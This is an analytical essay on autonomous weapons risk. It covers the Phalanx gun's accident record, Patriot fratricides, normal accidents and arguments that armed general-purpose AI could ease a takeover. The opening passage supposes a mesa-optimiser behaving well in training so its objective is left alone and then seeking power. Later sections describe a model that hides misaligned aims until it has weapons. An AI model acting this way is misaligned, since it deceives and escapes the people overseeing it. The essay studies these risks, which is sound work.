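Some AI researchers worry that training can produce a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may not be the one its developers trained it for. According to *Institutional AI*, a mesa-optimiser that cared about what happened after training might have reason to behave well during training, so that its developers left its objective alone, and to seek power later.

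Simple systems have already learned goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them instead of opening the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then cut down all the trees in new environments. Both had done well in training, which is why this kind of fault can go unnoticed.

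Unlike these agents, an image classifier only labels pictures and cannot take actions to pursue a goal, though its mistakes could get someone killed.

The worry makes more sense for a learned controller. Suppose a contractor trained a program by trial and error to decide which of a ship's weapons should fire at what, and rewarded it for every simulated target it destroyed. The program might learn to favour destroying targets over protecting the ship. If every object in the simulation was hostile, tests in the same simulation wouldn't reveal the problem, and it might go unnoticed until the ship shot down an aircraft that wasn't hostile and killed its crew.

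That would be an aim of its own in a loose sense, and it could go unnoticed until the ship met something new. The controller still wouldn't be a general agent, because it could only assign weapons. It would resist shutdown only if its training had included shutdown and some way to avoid it. Someone would have to build both in, perhaps carelessly, by training the controller in a simulation where operators sometimes interrupt it and lower its score.

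Thorstad doubts that misplaced aims will grow into anything catastrophic, because the known examples involve very simple systems and broader training should make such crude mistakes rarer. That may be right, but part of the evidence is that GPT-4o, a language model, gave sensible answers when Thorstad asked whether it would hoard keys or infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. What a model writes about a situation is weak evidence of how it would act in one. The systems known to have learned crude aims also couldn't plan around their operators, whereas more capable systems might be able to, and are harder to check for subtler aims.

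### Could updates add abilities over time?

The U.S. Navy describes a continuous programme of Phalanx production, upgrades and overhauls since 1978. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, Block 1, in 1988, extended the radar's search up to the vertical to catch diving missiles. Block 1A added a computer that could handle more complicated calculations against manoeuvring targets. It also gave the gun its first, basic connection to the ship's self-defence system.

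After more than four decades of upgrades, the Phalanx can engage more kinds of target, but it still only tracks and shoots at them. The changes have also been easy to notice. According to *Navy Overhauls Phalanx Ship Defense Weapon* (2013), converting an older gun to Block 1B, the version with the infrared camera, cost about $4.5 million, and a later radar kit cost $931,000. Military Aerospace's *Navy taps RTX Raytheon to upgrade radar-guided MK 15 Phalanx* reports a further round of upgrades and overhauls that should finish by January 2029. To turn the mount into a general agent, the Navy and RTX would have to fit a far more capable computer, put a general-purpose model on it and give that model something to do besides shoot, and it is hard to see how they could do all that by accident.

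The software that commands the gun is easier to change than the gun, and it is changing faster. Many of the Navy's Phalanx guns are on ships that use Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radars and weapons. Eckstein (2024), in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, reported that the Navy and Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, had written and fielded new software for destroyers shooting down missiles and drones in the Red Sea. In *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More*, Lockheed Martin describes plans to move the data processing for this work onto the ship, so that Aegis could keep "continually updating and refining its operations" in almost real time. The company is promoting its product, and nothing it describes amounts to general agency. But if a combat system updates itself at sea, the crew may not know exactly what has changed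 from one day to the next.

Connecting a weapon to other systems can matter as much as updating it. According to NavWeaps, the US Army's land version of Phalanx belongs to a network in which other radars detect an incoming mortar round and locate its launch point. The network then turns on warning lights, authorises the gun to fire and sends an armed drone after whoever launched the round. The gun itself is no more general than before, but the network can do several things that no Phalanx can do alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue that an AI agent's grades can change sharply when someone gives it tools or memory or puts it in a new setting, even if the underlying model stays the same.

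A general agent could end up in command through a series of additions, none of which looked like a step towards that. A navy might add a learned classifier one year, a program that recommends targets the next, and later a language model that drafts plans for the whole ship. Each would have its own budget and a sensible justification. People would notice every addition, but possibly nobody would be responsible for assessing the combined system.

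The narrow-weapon view is therefore secure for Phalanx as built and for any weapon that runs on fixed rules, and nearly so for a gun with a learned classifier. It gives no assurance about systems that might replace the gun or send it orders, and some defenders of autonomous weapons don't expect the replacements to be narrow. Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit and argued against campaigning for a ban, expects the autonomous weapons of the far future to reason about as well as the soldiers they replace. Bogosian considers this a safety feature because such a machine, like a good soldier, could be suspicious of strange or apparently unlawful orders. That may well be right, but a machine that can judge whether an order is lawful needs some model of the people who give orders, and it needs to be able to refuse. Much of the reason to trust Phalanx not to turn on its crew is that it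 can't model people or refuse orders.

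## The view that the real danger is accidents

People who hold the second of the four views think most of the danger comes from weapons firing at the wrong target by accident. A weapon can do this without having aims of its own, and the harm then depends on how soon someone stops it. They can agree that a Phalanx gun is too simple ever to plan against its crew and still worry about it, because it is also too simple to recognise that it has hit a friendly target.

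*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, makes this case in detail. To control an autonomous machine, an operator must be able to predict what it will do, so that it is used only where it works, and to correct it when the prediction is wrong. How bad a failure gets depends on what Scharre calls *damage potential*, the damage the machine can do before someone corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on the force of each shot, the rate of fire, the ammunition on board, the area within reach and the time people need to stop it.

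Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor. Suppose the sensor has a fault and takes friendly radars for enemy ones:

- HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has already picked. It can hit one wrong target, and the crew can then decline to launch another.
- The Harpy loitering munition searches for more than two and a half hours. It also destroys only one radar, but it has far longer to find a wrong one, and the crew may not be able to call it back.
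- A hypothetical drone that asks permission before each missile would probably make one mistake before its controllers began to refuse.
- A hypothetical drone that doesn't ask could go on attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles, possibly over thousands of miles.

By this measure, Phalanx is one of the less dangerous autonomous weapons. Its ammunition lasts only seconds, its range is short, and a crew stands by to stop it. Scharre calls any failure of this kind a loss of effective control, which is a much weaker condition than strict loss of control.

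### Why good engineering may not be enough

The claim that nobody can design such failures away comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called them *normal accidents*. By "normal" he meant that they are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, not that they are frequent. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't foresee. In a tightly coupled one, each failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in.

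Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light showing it was closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion. Engineers could have prevented any one of these faults if they had thought of it.

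Software contains many errors that could become part of such chains. Scharre cites figures of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of ordinary code, which rigorous testing can sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the lowest of these rates it would contain at least 2,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but testers can't try every combination of circumstances to find the harmful ones.

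A rare fault can also become likely over many encounters. If a weapon has a chance *p* of firing wrongly each time it meets a friendly aircraft, the chance of at least one wrong shot in *n* independent encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million and *n* at two million, that chance is 86%.

Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations* are more optimistic than Perrow. They point to the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, whose crews run complicated, dangerous machinery with excellent safety records. They credit habits such as deferring to whoever knows most about a problem and learning from failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) finds both schools too limited in scope for weapons that depend heavily on software, and traces part of the problem to how armed forces buy and develop that software. This seems right as far as it goes, since crews can't train to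 handle a bug that nobody has told them about.

### What close-in guns have done

Phalanx has been at sea since 1980, so people can check the theory against a record. The best-known accidents are these six.

| Ship and date | What happened | Casualties | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antrim, February 1983 | Wreckage of a destroyed target drone hit the ship | One civilian killed | None of the three below; the gun did its job |
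| El Paso, October 1989 | The gun fired again at a falling drone and hit the Iwo Jima | One officer killed, one sailor injured | Machine rule |
| Jarrett, February 1991 | The gun fired at a decoy cloud and hit the Missouri | None | Machine rule |
| Lake Erie, May 1994 | The gun fired two live rounds during a test in port | None | Maintenance error |
| Cheng Kung, September 1994 | The gun shot down the jet towing its target | Four civilians killed | Human order |
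| Yugiri, June 1996 | The gun shot down the jet towing its target | Two aircrew slightly hurt | Human order |

Of the six accidents, the one on the American frigate Antrim came closest to a gun harming its own ship. On 10 February 1983, during an exercise off the US East Coast, the frigate's Phalanx hit a target drone at close range, as intended. Debris bounced off the sea and struck the frigate, and the drone's leftover fuel started a fire. A civilian instructor on board died. A close-in gun destroys things that are about to hit the ship, and the pieces keep moving, so this accident can be explained without a faulty rule or careless order. No Phalanx hit its own ship with its own rounds in any of the six accidents.

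The El Paso, an American cargo ship, was taking part in a similar exercise about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia, with the assault ship Iwo Jima nearby. The El Paso's gun hit the drone. As the wreckage fell, the gun's program still treated it as a threat and fired again. Rounds struck the Iwo Jima's bridge, killing the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. The gun's rules all concern motion, and falling wreckage can evidently still meet them. Some accounts date the accident to Friday, 13 October 1989, but it must have happened on 11 October, because newspapers that Friday were already reporting that Kirtley had died on the Wednesday.

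On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses a missile's radar. The frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired a burst at the cloud. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, about four rounds hit the Missouri, two to three miles away. One went through thin metal and crossed a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

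Sources disagree about when this happened. The U.S. Department of Defense places it during a real attack, in which the British destroyer Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two alarms that day. The first was the real attack, before dawn. The missile was out of range of the Jarrett's gun, which did not fire. The second came in the afternoon, when another British destroyer, Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well dynamited by Iraqi troops and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The Missouri launched chaff, which came down between the two American ships, and the Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff.

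The afternoon version is more convincing because it accounts for which ships were present at each alarm, while the official version is a single paragraph in a study of exposure to depleted uranium. If the afternoon version is correct, there was no missile. Smoke led to a warning, chaff was launched in response, and the gun fired at the chaff, making this a small example of what Perrow called a normal accident. It is less clear why the gun took chaff for a missile. Chaff mostly drifts with the wind, so it should be too slow to pass the speed test, and the official account attributes the firing to an unexplained malfunction.

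The Lake Erie accident was more mundane. On 5 May 1994, sailors were testing the gun's firing circuit while the cruiser was at its berth in Pearl Harbor. They had not properly carried out the inspections that would have revealed two live rounds in the ammunition feed, and the gun fired both over Hawaii. The Navy believes they landed in undeveloped mountains.

The deadliest of the six accidents happened off Taiwan on 17 September 1994. A Learjet with four civilians aboard was towing a target past the frigate Cheng Kung, whose Phalanx gun was supposed to fire only once the jet had flown past. The captain, concerned that the gun would otherwise fire too late, had ordered automatic mode. No lookout was watching the jet, the missile officer was on the bridge helping with navigation, and nobody was using the remote panel with the button for breaking off an engagement. The ship radioed the pilot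 to prepare to pass overhead, and the weapons officer took the reply, "OK, ready", as clearance to fire. The gun fired 3.9 seconds too soon and destroyed the jet.

Other decisions had already removed much of the margin for error. The towing company had shortened the cable from the usual 13,000 feet or more to 10,000 because there were mountains near the shore. At the jet's speed of 250 knots, the target followed about 24 seconds behind it instead of at least 31. A technician had also extended the gun's detection range that day at the navy's request.

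Something similar happened west of Hawaii on 4 June 1996, when the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E that was towing a target. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from the destroyer picked them up. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the gun was suspected at first, but investigators found human error, as the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the jet was out of range. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At the jet's speed, the target would have been more than 20 seconds behind by the American figure but about half a second behind by the Japanese one, so the destroyer's crew may have had almost no room for a mistake.

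The table slightly oversimplifies the causes. An officer on the Cheng Kung gave the order, but the gun could not distinguish a jet from a target, and a gun that read friend-or-foe signals might not have fired. The US Navy tends to attribute such events to human error. The Naval Safety Center's *Afloat Weapons Negligent Discharges* describes at least nine cases in three years in which crews on American ships fired when or where they didn't mean to, with weapons ranging from machine guns to a long-range missile. It attributes all of them to personnel error and adds that the weapons worked as designed. Someone who agrees with Perrow could answer that a design is part of the cause if it allows a misheard phrase to result in gunfire. Scharre likewise declines to call the operators' wrong actions at Three Mile Island human error, because they were doing their best with misleading instruments.

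Four of the six accidents happened in exercises, which deliberately put friendly aircraft and ships close to a live gun, so the accident record may exaggerate how dangerous Phalanx is on an ordinary day at sea. But nobody has run it in automatic mode through a long naval war with friendly forces crowded around it.

### The Patriot shootdowns and the South African gun

The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system has a much longer range than Phalanx and has had worse accidents. It shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CNAS (2017) presented these shootdowns as a lesson for armed forces that were adding more automation.

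On 24 March, a Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The friend-or-foe system should have corrected this but performed badly, as it had in many training exercises. The battery was in a mode that required a person to approve each engagement, and the operator approved this one, killing the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question", a habit that researchers call *automation bias*. The case also illustrates nominal supervision, since the operator had full authority to refuse.

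After that, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent another shootdown. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack. But the battery was set to fire automatically, which the operator either didn't know or had forgotten, so switching it to "ready" made it fire. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never worked out why it homed in on the jet. The standby rule and the automatic setting together helped to cause the shootdown.

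The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. But 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which created millions of chances for a Patriot to encounter a friendly aircraft. The risk per encounter may therefore have been around one in a million or less. Both figures are fair measures. A weapon that fails this rarely per encounter can pass nearly every test and still kill its own side in a war with millions of encounters.

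The worst accident with an automatic gun happened on land in October 2007, when a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African army exercise. It killed nine soldiers, more than all six Phalanx accidents together, and wounded 14. The gun could operate under computer control, and early reports suggested a software fault, but the defence ministry later blamed an undetected mechanical failure. If the ministry was right, the accident is weak evidence about automated targeting, because the same failure could happen on a gun with no computer. It is still the nearest known case to the popular fear of an automatic gun firing on the troops around it.

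### When people make the mistake

Requiring people to approve every shot would guard against such accidents but could leave ships more exposed to attack, because people also make mistakes. The frigate Stark's Phalanx was on standby in 1987 when Iraqi missiles killed 37 of the ship's crew, compared with six deaths in all six Phalanx accidents. Nobody knows whether the gun would have stopped either missile. The captain said he avoided automatic mode because the gun might shoot down a friendly aircraft. His concern was reasonable, and the Cheng Kung and Yugiri accidents later showed that the risk was real.

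In a more recent case, a ship's crew decided to fire a long-range missile at a friendly jet. On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. The jet's two aviators ejected and survived. About a minute later the Gettysburg fired at a second jet, whose crew nearly ejected and saw the missile pass one or two plane lengths behind them.

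U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown mostly to human causes. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had trained too little with the rest of the group, the group lacked cohesion, and sailors on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and that its crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Investigators judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available.

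But the equipment had failed as well. The friend-or-foe system had broken down repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. The datalink that shares aircraft positions kept dropping out. The Tornado shootdown 21 years earlier was very similar. In both cases a crew mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, the friend-or-foe system failed to reveal the mistake, and human approval didn't prevent the shootdown because the person relied on the same wrong information as the machine.

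A human check adds most when the person has information the machine lacks and time to use it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov had no better sensor data than the computer, but he knew what a plausible attack would look like and had minutes to think. An operator watching a missile 2 km away has seconds, and usually has little information beyond what the radar provides.

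The choice between human and automatic firing depends on the threat. Scharre accepts automatic firing for close-in defence, where attacks can come too fast for people to respond. The argument for keeping a person in the loop applies mainly to weapons that search for targets, where a delay of half a minute would often matter little.

### How an accident could grow

Each of these accidents killed a few people and then stopped. Accidents could be the main danger of autonomous weapons only if much larger ones were possible, and there are three plausible ways they could happen.

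Every copy of an autonomous weapon that runs the same software has the same flaws. Suppose 100 ships meet the same confusing situation. If each has a crew with an independent 1% chance of firing wrongly, one ship will misfire on average, and all 100 will almost never misfire together. Now suppose the ships run the same program, and there is a 1% chance that it handles the situation wrongly. The average is still one misfire, but 99 times out of 100 no ship misfires, and the other time all 100 do. Scharre calls the worst outcome mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side at once. An enemy who found the flaw could also trigger it by hacking the weapons or feeding their sensors false data.

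Shared flaws are common in military software. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers at the same time when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. No one had found the bug in testing, though everyone knew the date line existed. In the Gettysburg case, a senior officer told reporters that the friend-or-foe problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system.

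Scharre contrasts this with people, who rarely all make the same mistake at once. That is broadly true, but it somewhat overstates how independent human errors are. Crews learn from the same manuals and instructors, and if Patriot operators as a group trusted the system without question, their errors were correlated too.

Harm can also grow when trained components meet conditions unlike those in their training. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) stresses that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can in principle trace afterwards why an input produced a given output. The unexplained F/A-18 shootdown suggests that such tracing has limits in practice. Still, a trained classifier is considerably harder to trace because nobody wrote its rules.

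An image classifier's mistakes can also look bizarre to people. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, classifiers identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Classifiers have improved a great deal since then, and a navy would test one far more thoroughly. But a high confidence score still means little when the image is unlike anything in the training data, and an enemy has good reason to look for such images. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues more generally that military AI could reduce human error while introducing new kinds of mistakes.

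These two problems make each other worse. If a navy trained a classifier on clear skies and then sent 20 ships with it into a dust storm, all 20 could start misidentifying the same aircraft at the same time. Their crews would struggle to correct each other because every ship would show the same wrong result.

The last and most worrying possibility is that opposing systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. Scharre compares this to stock markets. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the first official report, one automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs then drove the price down further. The causes are still in dispute, partly because prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Regulators responded with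 automatic trading halts for when prices drop too fast. These took effect more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but war has no equivalent of an exchange that can suspend the fighting.

A military version might start with two rival states patrolling a disputed strait with armed drones. Each state lets its drones return fire without human approval because it expects the other to jam its radio links. One drone mistakes a radar signal for an attack and fires. The other side's drones fire back, and because this attack is real, the first side's drones fire again. If each reply takes two seconds and officers need a minute to understand what is happening, the drones could fire 30 replies before anyone steps in.

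In practice the shooting would probably end sooner, because drones carry only a few missiles each. The clash could become a war only if it drew in other forces or political leaders took it for a deliberate attack. The danger therefore depends heavily on what people believe in the hours afterwards. Governments could reduce it by talking to each other, but during a crisis they may not believe what they hear. The Soviet leadership could have called Washington in 1983, but a denial would have proved little, since the United States would have denied a real attack too.

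None of the accidents above involved opposing automated weapons setting each other off. The closest case involved forces on the same side, the day after a Patriot shot down the Tornado. Another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, in evident danger, fired and destroyed the radar. No one died. Since one automated system and one frightened person were enough to cause this, the incident suggests that the mechanism is realistic, but it doesn't show how far the fighting would go. Phalanx adds little to this risk because it fires only at things that approach its own ship at close range. An armed drone on patrol adds more because, as Scharre points out, sending one out before a war has begun may leave the drone to decide whether to start the fighting.

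Even a large accident of this kind would not be a takeover, since no person or machine would gain power from it. It usually wouldn't be a loss of control in the strict sense either, because weapons run out of fuel and ammunition, and the surviving people can switch off any that still work. But an accidental war between nuclear powers could kill as many people as some takeovers would, and it wouldn't require any advance in AI. Even someone who mainly fears misaligned machines therefore has a strong reason to take the accident view seriously.

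### Losses that automation prevents

One objection to this view is that a count of accidents leaves out the people saved when the weapon works. On 30 January 2024 a Houthi anti-ship missile came within a mile of the American destroyer Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. Nobody was hurt. At 300 metres a second, a missile one mile away is a little over five seconds from impact. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, citing CNN, reports that American destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more.

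Whether the Gravely's gun was in automatic mode is not public, so the case doesn't prove that the program should decide when to fire. But even in manual mode, the machine tracks the missile and aims the gun, and no sailor could have done either in the time available. Nobody can say how many people would have died if the missile had hit, but a destroyer carries around 300, so one interception like this may well have saved more lives than were lost in all six Phalanx accidents.

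Defenders of automation can also point out that more of it would have prevented some of the accidents. The US Army's land version of Phalanx automatically creates a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. A similar feature might have saved the Learjet and the A-6E. The Army also has a person check that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft are in the way before authorising the gun to fire. Scharre favours this kind of arrangement, in which the machine does the precise work and a person can still refuse permission to fire.

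It works when the person has enough time to check. A crew in the Gravely's position has almost no time, so its safety depends mainly on choices made earlier, such as when to switch the gun to automatic and how close to let friendly aircraft fly.

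## The view that arming general-purpose AI makes a takeover easier

A Phalanx gun can't plan around its crew, but someone could take an AI system that can and connect it to the network that sends the gun its orders, or to a fleet of armed drones. People who hold the third view worry about such connections and expect armed forces to make them deliberately, for sensible military reasons. A misaligned system would then have weapons without having to steal or build them.

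Omar Khursheed and Alex Turner made this case in August 2026 in the post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, treats the post as a summary of a view common among AI safety researchers, and disagrees with it. The argument has five steps:

1. Armed forces give general-purpose AI access to weapons through ordinary procurement.
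2. At least one of the systems with that access is misaligned, and the people who bought it don't know.
3. Because it has access, the system needs less ability to seize power than it otherwise would.
4. Military secrecy hides early warnings that might have led people to take the access away.
5. A takeover is therefore more likely than if nobody had armed the AI.

Khursheed and Turner's main claims concern procurement, ability and secrecy. These claims matter only if armed systems are misaligned, because if every system did what its operators intended, the only danger would come from the operators.

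### Ordinary procurement

General-purpose AI already influences what American forces attack. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through a Palantir platform. Claude helped generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers working in parallel could still have checked each target with some care, and the figure doesn't show that a model fired any weapons. A takeover would need a system that can send orders to weapons, or one whose proposals people approve without checking. So the evidence only partly supports this step of the argument.

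Competition may push armed forces to rely more on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes countries that feel they must match each other's military AI, and gives 2028–2030 as the Chinese and Russian target for major automation. Suppliers sometimes resist. According to The Nation (2026), Anthropic insisted in February 2026 on limits covering mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called current AI "nowhere near reliable enough" for such weapons. But one company's refusal has little effect if the buyer can get a similar model elsewhere.

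The argument assumes that the model is misaligned. Nobody has shown that a model in military use has aims that would lead it to seek power, but such aims would be hard to rule out, because a system that recognised a test could behave well until it had weapons. If the same model drafts target lists, schedules supplies and directs drones, misalignment could affect all three jobs, because its copies may share the same unwanted aim and wouldn't need to recruit each other.

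### How much access helps

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes the broader claim that sufficiently advanced AI could defeat all of humanity if it were directed at that goal. Khursheed and Turner address how advanced it would have to be. Steckler lists the main methods such a system could use: taking control of existing weapons, manufacturing its own, or getting leaders to order their forces to stand down. Manufacturing weapons takes factories and materials. Taking control of existing ones normally means getting past guards, locks and separate networks, but an army that lets AI run its drones has already let it past many of those barriers.

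Suppose that to take over, a misaligned system has to get weapons, avoid notice until it is ready and then keep power, and that it has a 10% chance of doing each. It would succeed one time in 1,000. If an army had already given it the weapons, it would succeed one time in 100. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the steps as independent, when in fact a system clever enough to complete one is more likely to complete the others.

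Arming an AI system adds most to the risk of a takeover when the system can plan around its overseers but couldn't get weapons on its own. A less capable system might cause terrible accidents with its weapons, but it wouldn't take over. A vastly superhuman system could probably get weapons anyway, so arming it would change little. Nobody knows how wide the range between these extremes is, or how long AI will stay in it. If AI stays there for years, arming it could bring the danger of a takeover forward by years.

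Seizing weapons also wouldn't be enough to give an AI system power. Drones need fuel, ammunition and repairs, so a system that seized a fleet would have to keep people or robots supplying it, or quickly use the fleet to threaten something that governments couldn't bear to lose. It seems almost certain that access to weapons would help a hostile system, but any estimate of how much is a guess.

### Secrecy and early warnings

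The best evidence on secrecy is a near miss in spring 2026. The US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board, according to CNN reporting summarised in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026). A source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war".

Armed people began to act on a false statement from the chatbot, which, as far as the reports show, controlled no weapon. Nothing suggests that the chatbot had aims of its own, but a misaligned system could make such a statement on purpose. A system that can influence what commanders believe can therefore influence the use of force, even under a rule that only people may fire.

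Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the public learned of the near miss only on 18 September. That was at least about three months after it happened. Other armed forces and AI developers could not have learned from it in the meantime unless the Pentagon told them privately.

Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes how classification makes it hard for Congress, the courts and other outside bodies to check national security decisions. When those decisions rely on AI, even the officials who make them may not understand how the system reached its recommendation. The Pentagon also withheld information about its AI contracts for months, citing national security, according to The Nation.

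This shows that secrecy delays public knowledge. The argument also assumes that the delay stops people from fixing the problem, which is less clear. The military may correct faults privately, and someone did eventually tell CNN about the ship. But a subtler warning might never reach a journalist, because an official who can see that a near-collision with China is news might still file a model's odd preference for one kind of target as a software bug.

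### Aguirre's argument from 2020

The physicist Anthony Aguirre raised an earlier version of this concern in a 2020 essay, which gave three reasons why people worried about catastrophic AI should care about autonomous weapons. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The essay considered machines that combine AI with physical arms, and excluded AI that only helps people with strategy or with identifying targets. General-purpose models have since entered military work by providing that kind of help. The concern did not extend to automated ship defences such as the Phalanx gun, which Aguirre considered uncontroversial and knew of nobody who wanted to ban.

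Aguirre's first reason was that governing autonomous weapons would be good practice for governing much more powerful AI. Both involve arms races, secrecy and possible loss of control. Aguirre wrote that early versions of both are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent. If governments can't agree to limit a weapon that few people like, they will probably struggle to limit a highly profitable technology.

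This assumes the practice would carry over. A treaty on drones might not cover a commercial chatbot that an army connects to its targeting software, and a rule requiring a human in the loop could produce only nominal supervision. A failed treaty might also make governments less willing to try again.

The second reason was that swarms of small drones could become weapons of mass destruction, which Aguirre defined as weapons that let one person kill many people with little support. The estimate assumes that a mass-produced drone costs $100 and that half the drones succeed, so each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling that to cover delivery gives $400 a death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths.

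The multiplication is correct and implies 200,000 drones, which Aguirre thought might fit in a 40-foot shipping container. Such a container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves a third of a litre per drone, roughly the volume of a soft-drink can. A very small drone could conceivably fit in that space, though tightly.

The estimate's inputs are uncertain because Aguirre was guessing about near-future technology. It also leaves out development costs and assumes that the 200,000th drone would find a victim as easily as the first, even after people had taken shelter or started shooting back. If each drone cost $1,000, only one in ten succeeded, and delivery still doubled the cost, each death would cost $20,000. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $2 billion, which many states but few terrorist groups could afford.

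Aguirre compared the swarm with a nuclear strike on San Francisco that might kill 200,000 people. A $100 million warhead would cost $500 per death, so a country that already has nuclear weapons would save little money by using the swarm instead, but the swarm is attractive because it doesn't require a nuclear programme.

Aguirre's definition matters more to the question of takeover than the price does. An army's commander needs the cooperation of its soldiers. Whoever controls a swarm, whether an officer or a misaligned AI, could have some of an army's force without that cooperation.

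The third reason was that autonomous weapons make war more likely. Suppose a war would kill *N* soldiers and has a probability *p* of leading to a nuclear war that kills *M* people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves *N* lives but raises the probability to *q*. Expected deaths are *N* + *pM* with soldiers and *qM* with machines, so the machines cost more lives than they save if

*q* − *p* > *N* / *M*.

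If *N* is 50,000 and *M* is one billion, a rise of more than one in 20,000 is enough. Aguirre's essay mistakenly gives the difference in deaths as (*q* − *p*)(*M* − *N*). This formula leaves out the benefit of saving the soldiers, so it implies that any rise would increase total deaths. Correcting the error barely affects the conclusion, because *M* is so much larger than *N*.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether machines raise the probability of war. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that they would, because replacing soldiers with machines spares an aggressor's public the deaths that give it a reason to oppose endless war. That is plausible, but machines may also make some crises easier to defuse. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike,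 saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

### When people give the orders

People could carry out a takeover without misaligned AI. Those who wanted to seize a state by force have normally needed many armed people, any of whom could refuse, stall or warn someone. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but elite units balked and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always prevent the use of force. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing, but the authorities imprisoned him and the troops went in anyway.

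A plot is much safer for the plotters if it needs fewer people. If a coup needs 50 officers and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that none of them does so is about 0.5%. If it needs five, the chance is 59%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so they tend to refuse together or not at all, but a smaller plot still has fewer people who might expose it.

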